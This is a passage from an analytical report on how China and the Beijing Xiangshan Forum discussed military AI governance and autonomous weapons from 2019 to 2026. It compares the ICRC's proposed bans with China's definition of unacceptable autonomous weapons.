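In an arms control white paper from the same month, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted, China added that "human primacy must be upheld" and that people rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* treated this as a restatement of China's existing position. China also denied in the white paper that it was taking part in any AI arms race, but said it "advances its military intelligence". "Military intelligence" here probably translates the Chinese term for "intelligentization", the programme that worries the critics.

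China has been no more willing to endorse other countries' principles. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in early 2026, its delegate promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence", but China and the United States both declined to join the final declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* noted that Israel and Russia also refused.

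On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, warned against giving algorithms power over life and death and said this could bring about the disaster in the film *The Terminator*, according to the ministry's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*. He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran.

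The English version of Jiang's answer includes a demand that humans control all relevant weapon systems. The Chinese version lacks this demand, though it includes the general principle of human primacy. The difference probably reflects editing rather than policy, since the demand appears in the Chinese original of the 2025 submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*.

Jiang's statement was sharper than the earlier papers, mainly because it responded to what a particular country was reportedly doing, while China had previously advised "major countries" in general. But China's standard had become less exact. In 2021 it had proposed asking whether a human can suspend a weapon at any time, a test that outsiders could at least try to apply. Jiang didn't use that test against the Pentagon or say how the PLA's own weapons would meet it.

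## What did the forum discuss about AI, and what followed?

Delegates to the Beijing Xiangshan Forum discussed the dangers of military AI in October 2019, two years before China submitted its first paper on regulating it. The 2023 forum had a separate session on the subject, and by 2026 it was one of the forum's main topics. But no meeting of the forum is known to have produced a rule, an agreed text or a commitment on military AI.

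### The 2019 debate

In 2019, Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, accepted that robots could save soldiers' lives by replacing them in combat, but said that this "also makes war easier", as Huang reported in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*. Lora Saalman of the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, shared her concern and said that a race to develop AI weapons could destabilise the global order. Delegates also worried that AI was widening the technological gap between powerful countries and the rest.

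Yao's argument depends on the idea that governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die. Robots would weaken this restraint on the attacker but would still kill people on the other side. The worry about the gap strengthens her argument, since a country with such machines could attack one without them and lose few of its own people. However, casualties do not restrain every government. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses.

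The 2019 forum also had an expert panel on science, technology and international security. Its members included Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the ICRC, who is also the main source on the 2023 AI session.

### What is known about the 2023 session

Before the tenth forum, Davison wrote that he would join a discussion on "strengthening international security governance of AI". This was probably the session's official title, because a session at the 2026 forum had a Chinese title with almost the same meaning, which Global Times translated as "Strengthening International AI Safety Governance". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the title alone does not show whether the speakers were meant to discuss weapons, accidents or both.

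The AI session was most likely one of the eight parallel sessions that China Daily counted. A participant's account in China-US Focus, which appears to describe the 2023 forum, mentions sessions on regional security, the Middle East, Europe, maritime crises, nuclear risk, AI and disaster relief. Chen described another on Northeast Asia, which makes eight. If that is the full list, AI was the only technology with a parallel session, and none of the four plenary titles mentions technology. The Northeast Asia session met on the afternoon of 30 October. The AI session may have met at the same time, but no known source gives its date.

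No known source names the chair or any speaker besides Davison, and there is no known transcript, summary or report of an exchange. The only evidence that Davison took part is what he wrote beforehand. The PIR Center noted that some of the forum's sessions were closed, which could explain the lack of records, but there is no evidence that this one was.

Journalists and officials also paid AI little attention. CGTN, the state broadcaster, put "AI technology" in the headline of its closing report, but the rest of the report covered nuclear risks, maritime crises and complaints about the United States without mentioning AI. Singapore's defence minister had raised AI at the 2018 forum but did not mention it in his plenary speech on 31 October 2023. *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2023) covers the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, crisis hotlines and the rivalry between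 the United States and China. The two wars and the recent dismissal of China's defence minister were bigger news than a panel on AI governance.

Xie Siqiang (2026), in *聚焦第十三届北京香山论坛｜推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障*, a commentary in the PLA's newspaper, recalled that Gilles Carbonnier, then vice-president of the ICRC, had called at an earlier forum for a binding international mechanism on technologies such as AI. Its purpose would be to keep lethal autonomous weapons from escaping effective human control. Xie did not give the year, but it may have been the tenth forum, because the ICRC had announced that Carbonnier would give a keynote speech in 2023.

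On 30 November 2023, a month after the forum, a reporter asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, for China's position on military AI. The question followed media reports that China and the United States might agree to limit unsupervised military uses of AI. According to *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用*, on the defence ministry's website (2023), Wu said that China wanted to seek consensus on standards and to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control at all times. He also opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. He cited the Global AI Governance Initiative and China's papers to the United Nations but not the forum's discussion, although this would have been an obvious time to mention it if it had produced anything China wanted to promote.

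### Davison's article

The fullest source on the 2023 session is an article Davison wrote in advance. It shows what the ICRC wanted to tell the forum, but not what he said there or how anyone responded. The ICRC's version is titled *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*. China Daily printed a shorter version, *AI's use deserves a humanitarian view* (Davison, 2023), on 30 October.

Davison named four risks:

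- AI could make autonomous weapons more dangerous.
- It could increase the harm that cyber operations and information warfare do to civilians.
- It could weaken the role of human judgement in armed conflict.
- Governments could use it to direct decisions about nuclear weapons, which he counted among the most worrying suggestions.

He treated autonomous weapons as a priority because armed forces were already developing them. The ICRC wanted governments to adopt new international rules that would:

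1. ban autonomous weapons that target people directly;
2. ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, such as those controlled by machine learning;
3. place clear and specific restrictions on all the others.

On 5 October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had jointly urged governments to finish negotiating such rules by 2026. Governments have since agreed only to further talks, so they will miss that deadline.

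In the ICRC's version, Davison saw "parallels" between these proposals and China's division of autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones to prohibit and acceptable ones to regulate. He also connected China's "people-centred approach" to AI with the ICRC's "human centred approach", which aims to keep human control and judgement in war. He encouraged China to do more to build international support for "clear legal red lines".

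China Daily left out the sentence about the parallels. It also cut a passage, flattering to China, on the ICRC president's meeting with Xi, so the editors may just have been saving space. Its readers learned that the ICRC welcomed China's initiatives, but not that China had proposed to ban any weapons.

Davison did not criticise China's definition in either version, but that doesn't mean the ICRC was satisfied with it. The organisation needs good relations with governments to do its work, and a guest who wants to persuade his hosts will naturally start with what they have in common. Both proposals combine a ban with regulation, but they would ban very different weapons.

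### A recallable weapon that targets people

Suppose an army launches a small flying munition over a battlefield. Its software searches the camera image for enemy soldiers and chooses one to attack. An operator watches the video and can call the munition back until the last moment, but it strikes if the operator does nothing.

Under the ICRC's rules, the munition is an autonomous weapon because it selects a target and applies force without human intervention. The first rule bans it because its target is a person. The ban applies even though the operator could intervene with the recall button, since the attack doesn't require the operator to act.

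Under China's definition, the munition is lethal but lacks other characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. The operator can stop it, it attacks soldiers rather than killing indiscriminately, and it presumably does not learn in flight. It arguably lacks full autonomy too, because a human supervises the whole attack. China's proposed ban would therefore not cover it, and it could count as acceptable if it complies with the law of war and stays under human control.

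Changing one feature at a time shows what each proposal depends on:

| Munition | ICRC's proposed rules | China's 2022 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Targets soldiers; operator can recall it | Banned | Can be acceptable |
| Targets soldiers; operator cannot recall it | Banned | Neither unacceptable nor acceptable |
| Targets tanks; operator can recall it; predictable | Restricted | Can be acceptable |
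| Targets tanks; operator can recall it; unpredictable | Banned | Not banned |

The ICRC's rules depend on what a weapon attacks and how predictable it is, while China puts much more weight on whether the weapon can be recalled. Both would allow a predictable weapon that attacks tanks, under certain conditions, and their positions are closest on this case. They disagree most about weapons that target people.

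The ICRC's test is easier to apply before a battle because designers decide in advance what a weapon will look for. Whether a munition can be recalled is less certain, because jamming its radio link in flight would change its classification from the first row of the table to the second.

There is also a good reason to treat people differently from tanks. The law of war protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and software may fail to recognise surrender or injury. An operator who can recall a munition might notice in time, but probably won't while watching many at once.

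The main objection to the ICRC's ban is that enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets. If a machine could identify them more reliably than a frightened soldier can, banning it might lead to more civilian deaths. China's approach would not rule out such a weapon. The ICRC's second rule is also hard to apply, because modern image recognition generally relies on machine learning. A broad reading of it could ban many weapons that attack only vehicles. China's corresponding concern is much narrower, covering only machines that keep learning after launch and go beyond what humans expected.

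### AI at the forums of 2024 and 2025

Reports of the 2024 forum rarely mention AI. *Beijing forum accumulates momentum for global security* (Ma, 2024) covers Ukraine, the Middle East and the recovery of military contacts between China and the United States. The closest it comes to AI is a call by Vietnam's defence minister for cooperation on cybersecurity and other non-conventional threats. This is weak evidence that AI was off the agenda, since a magazine report could easily leave out a parallel session, as most accounts did in 2023.

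The 2025 forum included at least two relevant events, both on 17 September. One was an expert dialogue on "AI Technology Development and Governance", which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, described as a key item on the agenda. The dialogue fitted a new format that CGTN (2025) called "High-end Dialogues". The other event was a seminar on technological innovation and the evolution of warfare.

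Much of the discussion was about who benefits from AI. Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan who also runs the centre, said that a few developed countries and companies monopolised the core technology, and complained that their restrictions held back developing countries (Jiang, 2025, *Experts call for cooperation on tech upgrades*). He offered open-source AI as a remedy, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The worry about a technological gap had thus persisted six years after the 2019 forum, but Chen was talking more about economic development than war. Open-source models might narrow the economic gap, but they would also make AI easier to adapt for weapons.

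Chinese speakers also discussed military AI. You Guangrong of the Academy of Military Science said that unmanned and AI-powered equipment was blurring the line between military and non-military uses. He called on countries to govern AI together while staying open to technology rather than isolating themselves.

Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, wanted countries to govern military AI under the United Nations. China Daily published two versions of what he said about consensus. *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance* (Li, 2025) quotes him as saying that governing military AI "has become a fundamental consensus", while Jiang reported him as saying that it must be one. Jiang's version is easier to believe, since the forum produced no agreement on the subject.

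### The 2026 forum

Xie Siqiang wrote on 15 September that AI was more prominent on the 2026 forum's agenda than before, with interviews, parallel sessions and closed academic seminars on the subject. VOV World's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum 2026 focuses on global security hotspots* (2026) reports that delegates from countries including Brazil, Germany, France and Russia attended a preparatory meeting in May, where they joined roundtables on topics including how to govern the military use of emerging technologies.

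The best-documented event is the public interview session on 15 September, which had almost the same title as the 2023 session. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology moderated it. Feng and Shen (2026) reported in *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* that he had two guests. One was Vladimir Norov, a former foreign minister of Uzbekistan and former head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China and Russia. The other was Obaid Al Ketbi, a retired general from the United Arab Emirates.

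Norov described the military risks in more detail. He warned that autonomous weapons, drones that identify their own targets and AI "hallucinations" (confident but false outputs) could cause military misjudgements. He said effective human control must never be given up, but thought a complete ban on military AI unrealistic. Xie Luying (2026) reported in *第十三届北京香山论坛|与会人士呼吁凝聚共识，推动人工智能向善发展* that he instead proposed a system modelled on nuclear arms control for sharing information about high-risk military AI, with governments, technology companies and research institutes all taking part.

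This is one of the most concrete ideas on record from any of the forum's AI discussions, but the nuclear model may not work well for AI. Countries can warn each other before a missile test because a test is a single event that others can usually detect. A country could keep quiet about a software update that lets a drone choose its own targets, because others can't see it from outside. The published accounts do not explain what would count as high-risk information or who would check that countries reported it.

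Al Ketbi asked governments to set clear red lines for military AI and called for security audits of multinational AI companies that operate in conflict areas. He also wanted people to know who had developed a system, who was using it and why. Companies would take responsibility for their products, and experts would carry out verification. His call for verification went further than China's 2022 paper, which proposed no inspections. However, he is not reported to have said where the red lines should be or whether the experts could inspect armed forces as well as companies.

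Norov also supported China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which he described as an institution for human oversight of AI. The articles by Feng and Shen and by Xie Luying both gave his support prominence, as one would expect of Chinese state media. Neither reports a disagreement between the speakers. David Santoro, who runs the American think tank Pacific Forum, was less hopeful about formal agreements, telling Global Times that AI arms control was not yet possible and that talking was the best anyone could do for now.

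In a speech the next day, Defence Minister Dong Jun called for more dialogue as rivalries over AI and outer space grew, and for major powers to play a bigger role in security, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). In published accounts of his 2023 keynote, Zhang Youxia had spoken only of "emerging fields". AI had since become important enough for China's defence minister to mention by name, although a call for dialogue does not commit the PLA to anything.

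Foreign delegates raised AI too. Chu (2026), in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*, a Reuters report, covered the concerns of representatives from five countries:

- Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, said that the pressing question was how to build an international order, not who would be the most powerful.
- Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, said that AI speeds up decisions while disinformation can destroy public trust before governments are able to respond.
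- Bangladeshi, Malaysian and Laotian representatives also expressed concern about AI.

Jurg Lauber, by then a vice-president of the ICRC, said that preserving human judgement over the use of force was becoming more urgent as weapons grew more autonomous. He acknowledged some benefits of AI and noted that cheap drones were stretching and blurring front lines. The spread of these drones complicates the fear of a widening gap that delegates had voiced in 2019, because poorer armies can afford them even if they cannot afford the most advanced systems.

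Yao feared that leaders would choose war more readily if machines did the fighting, while Ali worried that speed would leave leaders less time to find out that a report is false before they act on it. Keeping soldiers or operators in control of weapons would do little about Yao's concern, since humans would still decide whether to go to war. It could help with Ali's, but only if people have enough time to intervene.

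### Did the forums agree on anything?

Xie Siqiang claimed that participants in earlier forums had reached a "basic consensus" that humans must control military AI and that international rules must constrain it. He cited no declaration or vote, only Carbonnier's remark and a warning by Lampros Stergioulas, a professor in the Netherlands who holds a UNESCO chair in AI, that militarised AI could threaten the world as nuclear weapons do. Two speakers can't establish a consensus among hundreds of delegates. Even if everyone accepted the principle, they could still disagree about the recallable munition, since both the ICRC and China say they want human control.

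Chu reported no agreed text from the 2026 forum either. This is unsurprising, because Xiangshan is for discussion rather than negotiating treaties, and many participants have no authority to commit their governments.

Chinese and American leaders made more progress in their own meetings. Xi and Biden agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI risks, and in Lima in November 2024 they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement addressed one of the dangers in Davison's article, but it was not legally binding and did not cover autonomous weapons.
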